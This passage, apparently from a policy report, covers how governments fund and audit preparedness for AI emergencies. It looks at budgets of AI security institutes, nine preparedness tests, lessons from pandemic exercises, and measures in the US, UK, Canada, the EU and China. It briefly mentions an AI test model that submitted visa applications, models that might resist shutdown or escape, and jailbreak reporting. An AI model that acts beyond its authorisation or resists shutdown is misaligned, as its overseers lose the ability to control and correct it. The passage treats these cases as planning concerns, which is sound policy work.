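Spending on rare events is safest from cuts when it also pays for services people use routinely. If a laboratory that monitors for engineered viruses also tracks seasonal influenza, hospitals have a reason to oppose its closure. Cyber defences and backup payment systems have the same advantage. However, everyday work can displace preparation until nobody in the laboratory has practised for the rare event in years. Reserving a few posts for preparation and requiring a yearly drill would prevent most of this.

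A standing emergency fund lets a government pay for its response without waiting for a vote, but only if the fund has enough money in it. The United States' Public Health Emergency Fund held about $57,000 at the start of the Zika epidemic in 2016. President Barack Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion that February, and Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September. A full fund, however, tempts politicians who need money for something else. Mexico abolished its well-known disaster fund in 2020. A fund therefore needs a rule for refilling it and a narrow definition of what it may pay for.

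Another option is a small plan with an expansion agreed in advance. The legislature funds a core team and decides what would trigger more money, and how much. This suits people who doubt the forecasts, because they agree to large spending only if the evidence changes. It works well for things a government can buy in days, such as overtime, extra computing power and contracts with outside engineers, but poorly for grid repairs that take three years or specialists who have yet to be trained. A later legislature can also break the promise.

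An end date forces someone to justify a programme again, though the programme often continues anyway. Congress created the federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2002 as a three-year measure and has repeatedly extended it. An end date can also close a useful programme by accident. Parts of the main US law on pandemic preparedness lapsed in September 2023 because Congress didn't renew them in time. Under a better rule, a programme would shrink to its core team if nobody acted, and people who don't work for it would carry out the review.

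Governments can also charge AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the firms it oversees. A 0.1% charge on a company that earns $50 billion a year from AI would raise $50 million a year, and the amount would grow with the industry. It is also fair for those who create a risk to help pay for managing it. But officials may be lenient with firms that pay their salaries, particularly if there are only four or five of them. American drug companies negotiate the fees they pay to the Food and Drug Administration every five years, which gives them influence over how the agency works. The law should set the rate of an AI charge and send the money to the treasury, and the legislature should decide separately how much the planners receive.

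For most governments, the best combination is probably a small tax-funded core team, everyday programmes that other departments want anyway, and an agreed plan to expand for the rest. Charges can help cover the cost, as long as the core team does not depend on them.

### What governments spend now

The UK AI Security Institute has the largest budget of any body of its kind whose funding is easy to compare with America's. Britain's science and technology department gave it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). That is less than £1 per person a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the institute's budget to £100 million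 a year.

The US counterpart has had a harder year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure and 3 cents per American. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

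The 2026 budget gives the centre little protection because it sets no minimum for the centre's work. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress told the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research, but only "up to" $10 million of that on expanding NIST's work through the centre.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, although the same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than a quarter, excluding projects added by members of Congress. In June, a House committee also advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In the American system, an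 authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget, and the stopgap law now funding the government expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Both bodies mainly pay for research and testing. The British institute tests models, develops technical standards and funds outside research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one £5 million programme, which offers grants of up to £200,000. The larger American budget would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysis of Chinese models. It is also meant to speed up the adoption of American AI, which could conflict with the testing work, since the body may have to report that an American model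 is dangerous.

The budgets of AI testing institutes don't pay for backup controls at water plants, offline payment networks or engineers on standby to disconnect a data centre. Britain's October package funds related defences, including £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A minister asked what the country spends on AI emergencies should list testing and defences separately, because a testing institute can warn of an emergency but has no means of stopping it.

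### How protected budgets go wrong

Protecting a budget from careless cuts also protects it from sensible ones. In 1925 the United States set up a helium reserve, largely to supply airships. Airships fell out of use, and although the reserve later supplied rocketry and medicine, it was about $1.4 billion in debt by the 1990s. The government didn't finish selling it until 2024. When a government sets up an AI programme, it should state at the outset what would make the programme unnecessary.

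A single supplier can also take up too much of a budget. In 2021 the New York Times reported that for most of the previous decade, anthrax vaccines from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, had taken up nearly half of the yearly budget of America's emergency medical stockpile. Anthrax is a real threat, but the stockpile also had to pay for masks, whose makers had fewer lobbyists. AI planning is vulnerable to the same problem because the firms that understand the danger also sell the defences. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits may do a lot of good, but a laboratory that builds its work around them will find it hard to switch suppliers, or to tell ministers that one of those models is unsafe. Governments should make sure such a laboratory can run its essential work on at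 least one system from another source.

The last danger is basing the case for funding on a forecast date. If a department wins its money by telling ministers that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029, it will look foolish in January 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived, even if the danger is as great as ever. It should give a probability from the start and say what would lead it to revise that estimate.

In the earlier worked example, the planner gave a weight of 0.25 to a group that put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at 60%, and 0.75 to sceptics who put it at 5%. The first group therefore saw a 40% chance that AGI would not arrive by then, and the sceptics saw a 95% chance. If it doesn't arrive, the first group's new weight is (0.25 × 0.40) ÷ (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.95), or about 0.12. The planner should then trust that group about half as much as before, ask both groups for new forecasts, and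 recalculate whether the programme is worth its cost. If the department publishes this rule when it first asks for the money, the absence of AGI by the end of 2029 will lead to a smaller budget or one justified on different grounds, and ministers will have less reason to feel misled.

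## How to judge whether a government is prepared

A department that has kept its budget for several years should be able to show what the money bought. An AI crisis would show whether the plan works, but too late to fix it, so auditors need evidence beforehand that each part of the response would work if ministers needed it tomorrow.

| Test | Evidence that would meet it | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
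| A named decision-maker | An official and two deputies who know what they may order, and whom other departments also name when asked | A committee's terms of reference |
| Written triggers | Thresholds that each have a data source and an action, with a record of how last year's incidents would have scored | A promise to act on "serious" risks |
| Powers checked by lawyers | A signed legal opinion and a draft order for each step, including one for a company that refuses | A belief that some emergency law would cover it |
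| Technical staff within hours | Engineers who answer an unannounced weekend call and start work within four hours | A list of experts |
| Backup communications | A day's drill without the usual phones, email or cloud services | Satellite phones in a cupboard |
| Contacts abroad | A log of test calls to named officials, including some in a rival country | A joint declaration |
| Repeated exercises | At least one a year, with the real office-holders and a different scenario each time | One exercise that ministers sent deputies to |
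| Faults fixed | A list of lessons with owners and deadlines, and a later exercise in which the fixes worked | Lessons "accepted in principle" |
| Money assigned | A budget line, signed contracts and a way to spend more within a day | An announced total |

Auditors shouldn't average the results, because one weak part can make the whole response fail. Suppose a response needs all nine things, each works 90% of the time, and they fail independently. The response works 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the time. If the backup phones work only half the time, that falls to about 22%. Improving the phones to 90% brings it back to 39%, while perfecting one of the other eight parts brings it only to 24%. These figures are too low because a real response could survive some failures, but it still makes sense to fix the weakest part first.

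### What happened to the pandemic plans

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Within months both were struggling with COVID-19, even though both had plans for a pandemic and had recently rehearsed one.

Britain's planning for a pandemic would have passed the test on exercises but not the one on fixing faults. Its rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, took place over three days in October 2016. About 950 people from central and local government, the health service and prisons worked through the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic expected to kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The official report concluded that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", and listed 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020 officials had fully dealt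 with only eight of them, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

Cygnus did prompt officials to draft a pandemic bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Parliament passed that act in under a week.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, a new influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants were confused about which federal department was in charge, states didn't know how to ask for supplies, and American factories couldn't make enough protective equipment. The draft report is dated October 2019, about three months before the first confirmed American case of COVID-19. That was too little time to build mask factories, but officials could have settled who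 was in charge. Instead, the government changed the lead agency in March 2020, in the middle of the response.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national strategy, which dated from 2011, dealt with influenza. It focused on coping with a disease that nobody could stop, so the country had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people on a large scale. In February 2016, officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice and discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but the strategy did not change.

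An AI plan that prepares for only one kind of crisis could fail in the same way. Auditors can check for this weakness by choosing the scenario themselves and keeping it secret until the exercise begins. The Inquiry also recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six. Those publication deadlines would suit AI, but three years between exercises is too long for a technology that changes this quickly.

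Such checklists have some value. Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that countries with higher scores on the index tended to lose fewer people to COVID-19, after adjusting for age and uncounted deaths. But the United States did much worse than its score suggested, which shows that a government can still waste its advantages.

### The United States

The Super Intelligence Force that President Donald Trump announced on October 4, 2026, deals with AI in general, because "super intelligence" is his term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

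Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period. That period ends on about February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, its first, the group asked the president's science advisers for a report on risk. The report is to cover cyberattacks and threats to essential services, biological dangers and other uses of AI that could do harm as well as good, and "model control and accountability", the topic closest to loss of control.

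The most useful project for emergency planning is the incident-reporting system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to review and develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders warning companies that "delayed notification" will not be tolerated. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. However, the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and a warning is hard to enforce without a deadline or a penalty, both of which state laws already have.

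The Super Intelligence Force would do badly on the test of a named decision-maker because it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton says that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against AI wrongdoing, but those bodies mostly investigate and punish, and an emergency needs someone who can disconnect a system immediately. In June, it was the Commerce Department that forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. In November, the Justice Department added its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is meant to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). The two groups' names are so similar that people could easily contact the wrong one.

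Clayton's group could still fix this, because its job is to coordinate departments. But it will first have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

It also builds on a voluntary accord between Trump and the heads of six AI companies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, expects the companies to form a self-regulatory body that would set standards for incident response. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the six companies to judge their own safety, and wants the task force to help write the procedures for reporting major incidents. Even good industry rules would leave a gap, because companies can't decide what the government does after they report an escape.

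#### The June 2026 executive order

Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is more specific. It gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Officials had 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking skills and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order forbids using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence.

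The US administration has done at least part of this. It set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Sharing this information is useful even to people who doubt the forecasts, because hospitals and banks need to fix their software anyway.

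The order comes close to meeting the test on triggers, because it requires a measured threshold and names the director of the National Security Agency to apply it. But crossing the threshold leads only to an offer of voluntary access. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that could help make a biological weapon, or that resisted shutdown, wouldn't count unless it was also good at hacking. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge how well the access works.

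A separate national security memo set an October deadline for a programme in which AI companies and security agencies would share intelligence about threats and test models together, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. An auditor should ask when the first joint test took place and what officials changed because of it.

#### A legal duty to plan for AGI

American law requires some officials to think about AGI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior leaders by April 1, 2026. The committee must study how AI might reach AGI, what rivals are doing, how people could override advanced systems, and how to defend against an enemy that uses them. It must meet at least every three months and report by January 31, 2027, with an unclassified version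 for the public.

This is a real duty with a deadline. The committee's co-chairs, the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are senior enough to act on what they learn. But the act doesn't define AGI, as Lawfare notes, so the committee could spend months defining it. The section also doesn't require exercises or a plan for an emergency inside the United States, and it expires at the end of 2027.

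*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), which Representative Pat Harrigan proposed in June, would go much further. It calls for an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon that would run exercises, write response plans for the scenarios it rehearses, and look for gaps in its legal powers and staffing. At least half of its technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. The amendment defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains. It covers more of the nine tests than anything in the executive order, but it is still a proposal and would prepare only one department.

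### Britain, Canada, the European Union and China

Britain's National Risk Register describes the emergencies the government thinks most serious. For each acute risk, officials write a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A crisis with a 4% chance over five years would score 3 for likelihood. But Britain has treated AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, and covered it in a separate analysis in July 2025. That makes sense for job losses and disinformation, but not for a sudden emergency such as a runaway AI system. Officials don't write the same kind of worst case for chronic risks, so local planners have no such scenario to rehearse.

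Britain is stronger on people and practice. The AI Security Institute employs testers who know the leading models, and the Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers broad emergency powers with short time limits. In autumn 2025 the government also ran Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise of the kind the Covid-19 Inquiry had asked for. The exercise shows that officials can learn from a failure, though doing so took several years and a public inquiry.

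In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the Ottawa workshop, whose report urged governments to prepare for superintelligence. But *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from June 2026, concentrates on persuading people to use AI. Matthew da Mota of the Canadian Shield Institute criticises it for treating sovereignty as an industrial question about chips and data centres. In the same expert forum, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security argues that the government should have named loss of control, concentration of power, great-power war and catastrophic misuse as security risks, and provided a mandate and a budget for addressing them.

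The Canadian government promises strong national AI safety capabilities and secure government systems, and says its investments will take account of national security, so the forum's organisers are slightly unfair to say the strategy doesn't address security. But these commitments don't specify who would act in an emergency. Canada has a Federal Emergency Response Plan that covers all hazards, and an auditor would want to know whether anyone has tested it on an AI scenario.

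The European Union has the clearest legal powers over AI models. Under its AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a formal alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine one that refuses. However, these powers are for regulating a market, and using them could take weeks. The police, power grids and armed forces that would handle an emergency belong to 27 national governments. In its preparedness strategy of March 2025, the Commission promised regular exercises across the EU, and auditors should check whether any of them involves a dangerous model.

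China has gone furthest in writing AI into its emergency system. Its national emergency plan includes AI security incidents, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. Since November 2025 China has also required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure, far sooner than California's 15-day deadline. But the published rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security failures, and outsiders have no independent audit to consult. Local officials who expect to be punished for bad news may also report late.

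### What exists, what is promised and what is unknown

| Government | What exists | What it has promised, or lawmakers have proposed | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A task force with named leaders, a group for sharing software flaws, and a legal duty on the Pentagon to study AGI | An incident-reporting system, a risk report, the Pentagon committee's report by January 31, 2027, and Harrigan's preparedness initiative | Who could order a shutdown in the first hour, and who takes over when the 120 days end |
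| United Kingdom | Expert testers, general emergency powers, and a recent national pandemic exercise | More money for the AI Security Institute and for infrastructure defences | Whether ministers have rehearsed a loss of control, and what would trigger action |
| Canada | A general emergency plan, and one day of scenario discussions with officials | Stronger AI safety capabilities, and a national security strategy | Whether any official has a mandate for AI emergencies |
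| European Union | Legal power to withdraw models, and scientists who can raise a formal alert | Regular exercises across the EU | How quickly the Commission could act, and how it would work with national governments |
| China | AI incidents in the national emergency plan, and reporting deadlines measured in hours | Better early warning and emergency response | Whether the plans cover loss of control, and how well they work in exercises |

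On this evidence, none of the five has shown that it passes all nine tests. The EU does best on powers over models, China on written procedures and Britain on technical staff. The United States is the most active. It also has the greatest need to decide who is in charge, because most of the leading companies are American.

The ranking could be wrong, because governments keep some plans secret. American presidents since Eisenhower have had classified draft orders ready for a national emergency, and the Pentagon committee may put part of its report in a classified annex. Governments have good reasons for this. If officials published a list of the systems they would disconnect first, attackers could use it to choose targets.

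Secrecy can hide failure just as easily. The British government didn't publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so hospitals and opposition politicians couldn't press it to act on the lessons. A security-cleared auditor from a body such as America's Government Accountability Office or Britain's National Audit Office could read the secret plan and publish only the results of the nine tests. Outsiders shouldn't assume that a government is prepared if it refuses even this kind of audit.

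Announcements need the same scrutiny. The June executive order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency without money may not be able to carry it out. Auditors can check whether each announcement has led to something they can test, such as a signed contract or an engineer they can reach by phone. February 2027 will be a good time to check, because the Pentagon committee's report will have come due and the task force's 120 days will have ended. If the two groups name different people as the decision-maker in an emergency, the United States will have repeated the mistake it found in the Crimson Contagion exercise.

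### Why governments do less

Governments give reasons for limiting or delaying AI regulation. The June order credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Clayton says the task force will assess risks while preventing overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly to reduce costs for businesses, and lawmakers have since agreed to the delay.

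Fear of falling behind is just as common. Trump has told the Super Intelligence Force to make sure America continues to lead the world. Canada's government worries that only 12% of its businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and wants 60% to use it by 2034. The government expects the countries that lead in AI to shape markets and the balance of power.

These are serious reasons to be careful about limits on AI development, which could delay useful products while a rival carries on, but they apply much less to the nine tests. Naming a deputy or testing a satellite phone doesn't delay a company's release of a model. Emergency powers are the exception. Investors may fear that a minister could switch off a product overnight, and the June withdrawal showed that this fear has some basis. But the United States brought about that withdrawal without a dedicated AI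 emergency law, so refusing to write one doesn't protect companies. A law with an expiry date and a right of appeal would protect them better.

A country that doesn't expect to build AGI can also excuse itself by saying that planning for it is someone else's job. Devlen replies that such a country has all the more reason to influence the rules while it still can. It may have little influence over Washington or Beijing, but it has full control over whether its own hospitals can work for a week without a foreign model, and it can test this by switching the model off for a day.
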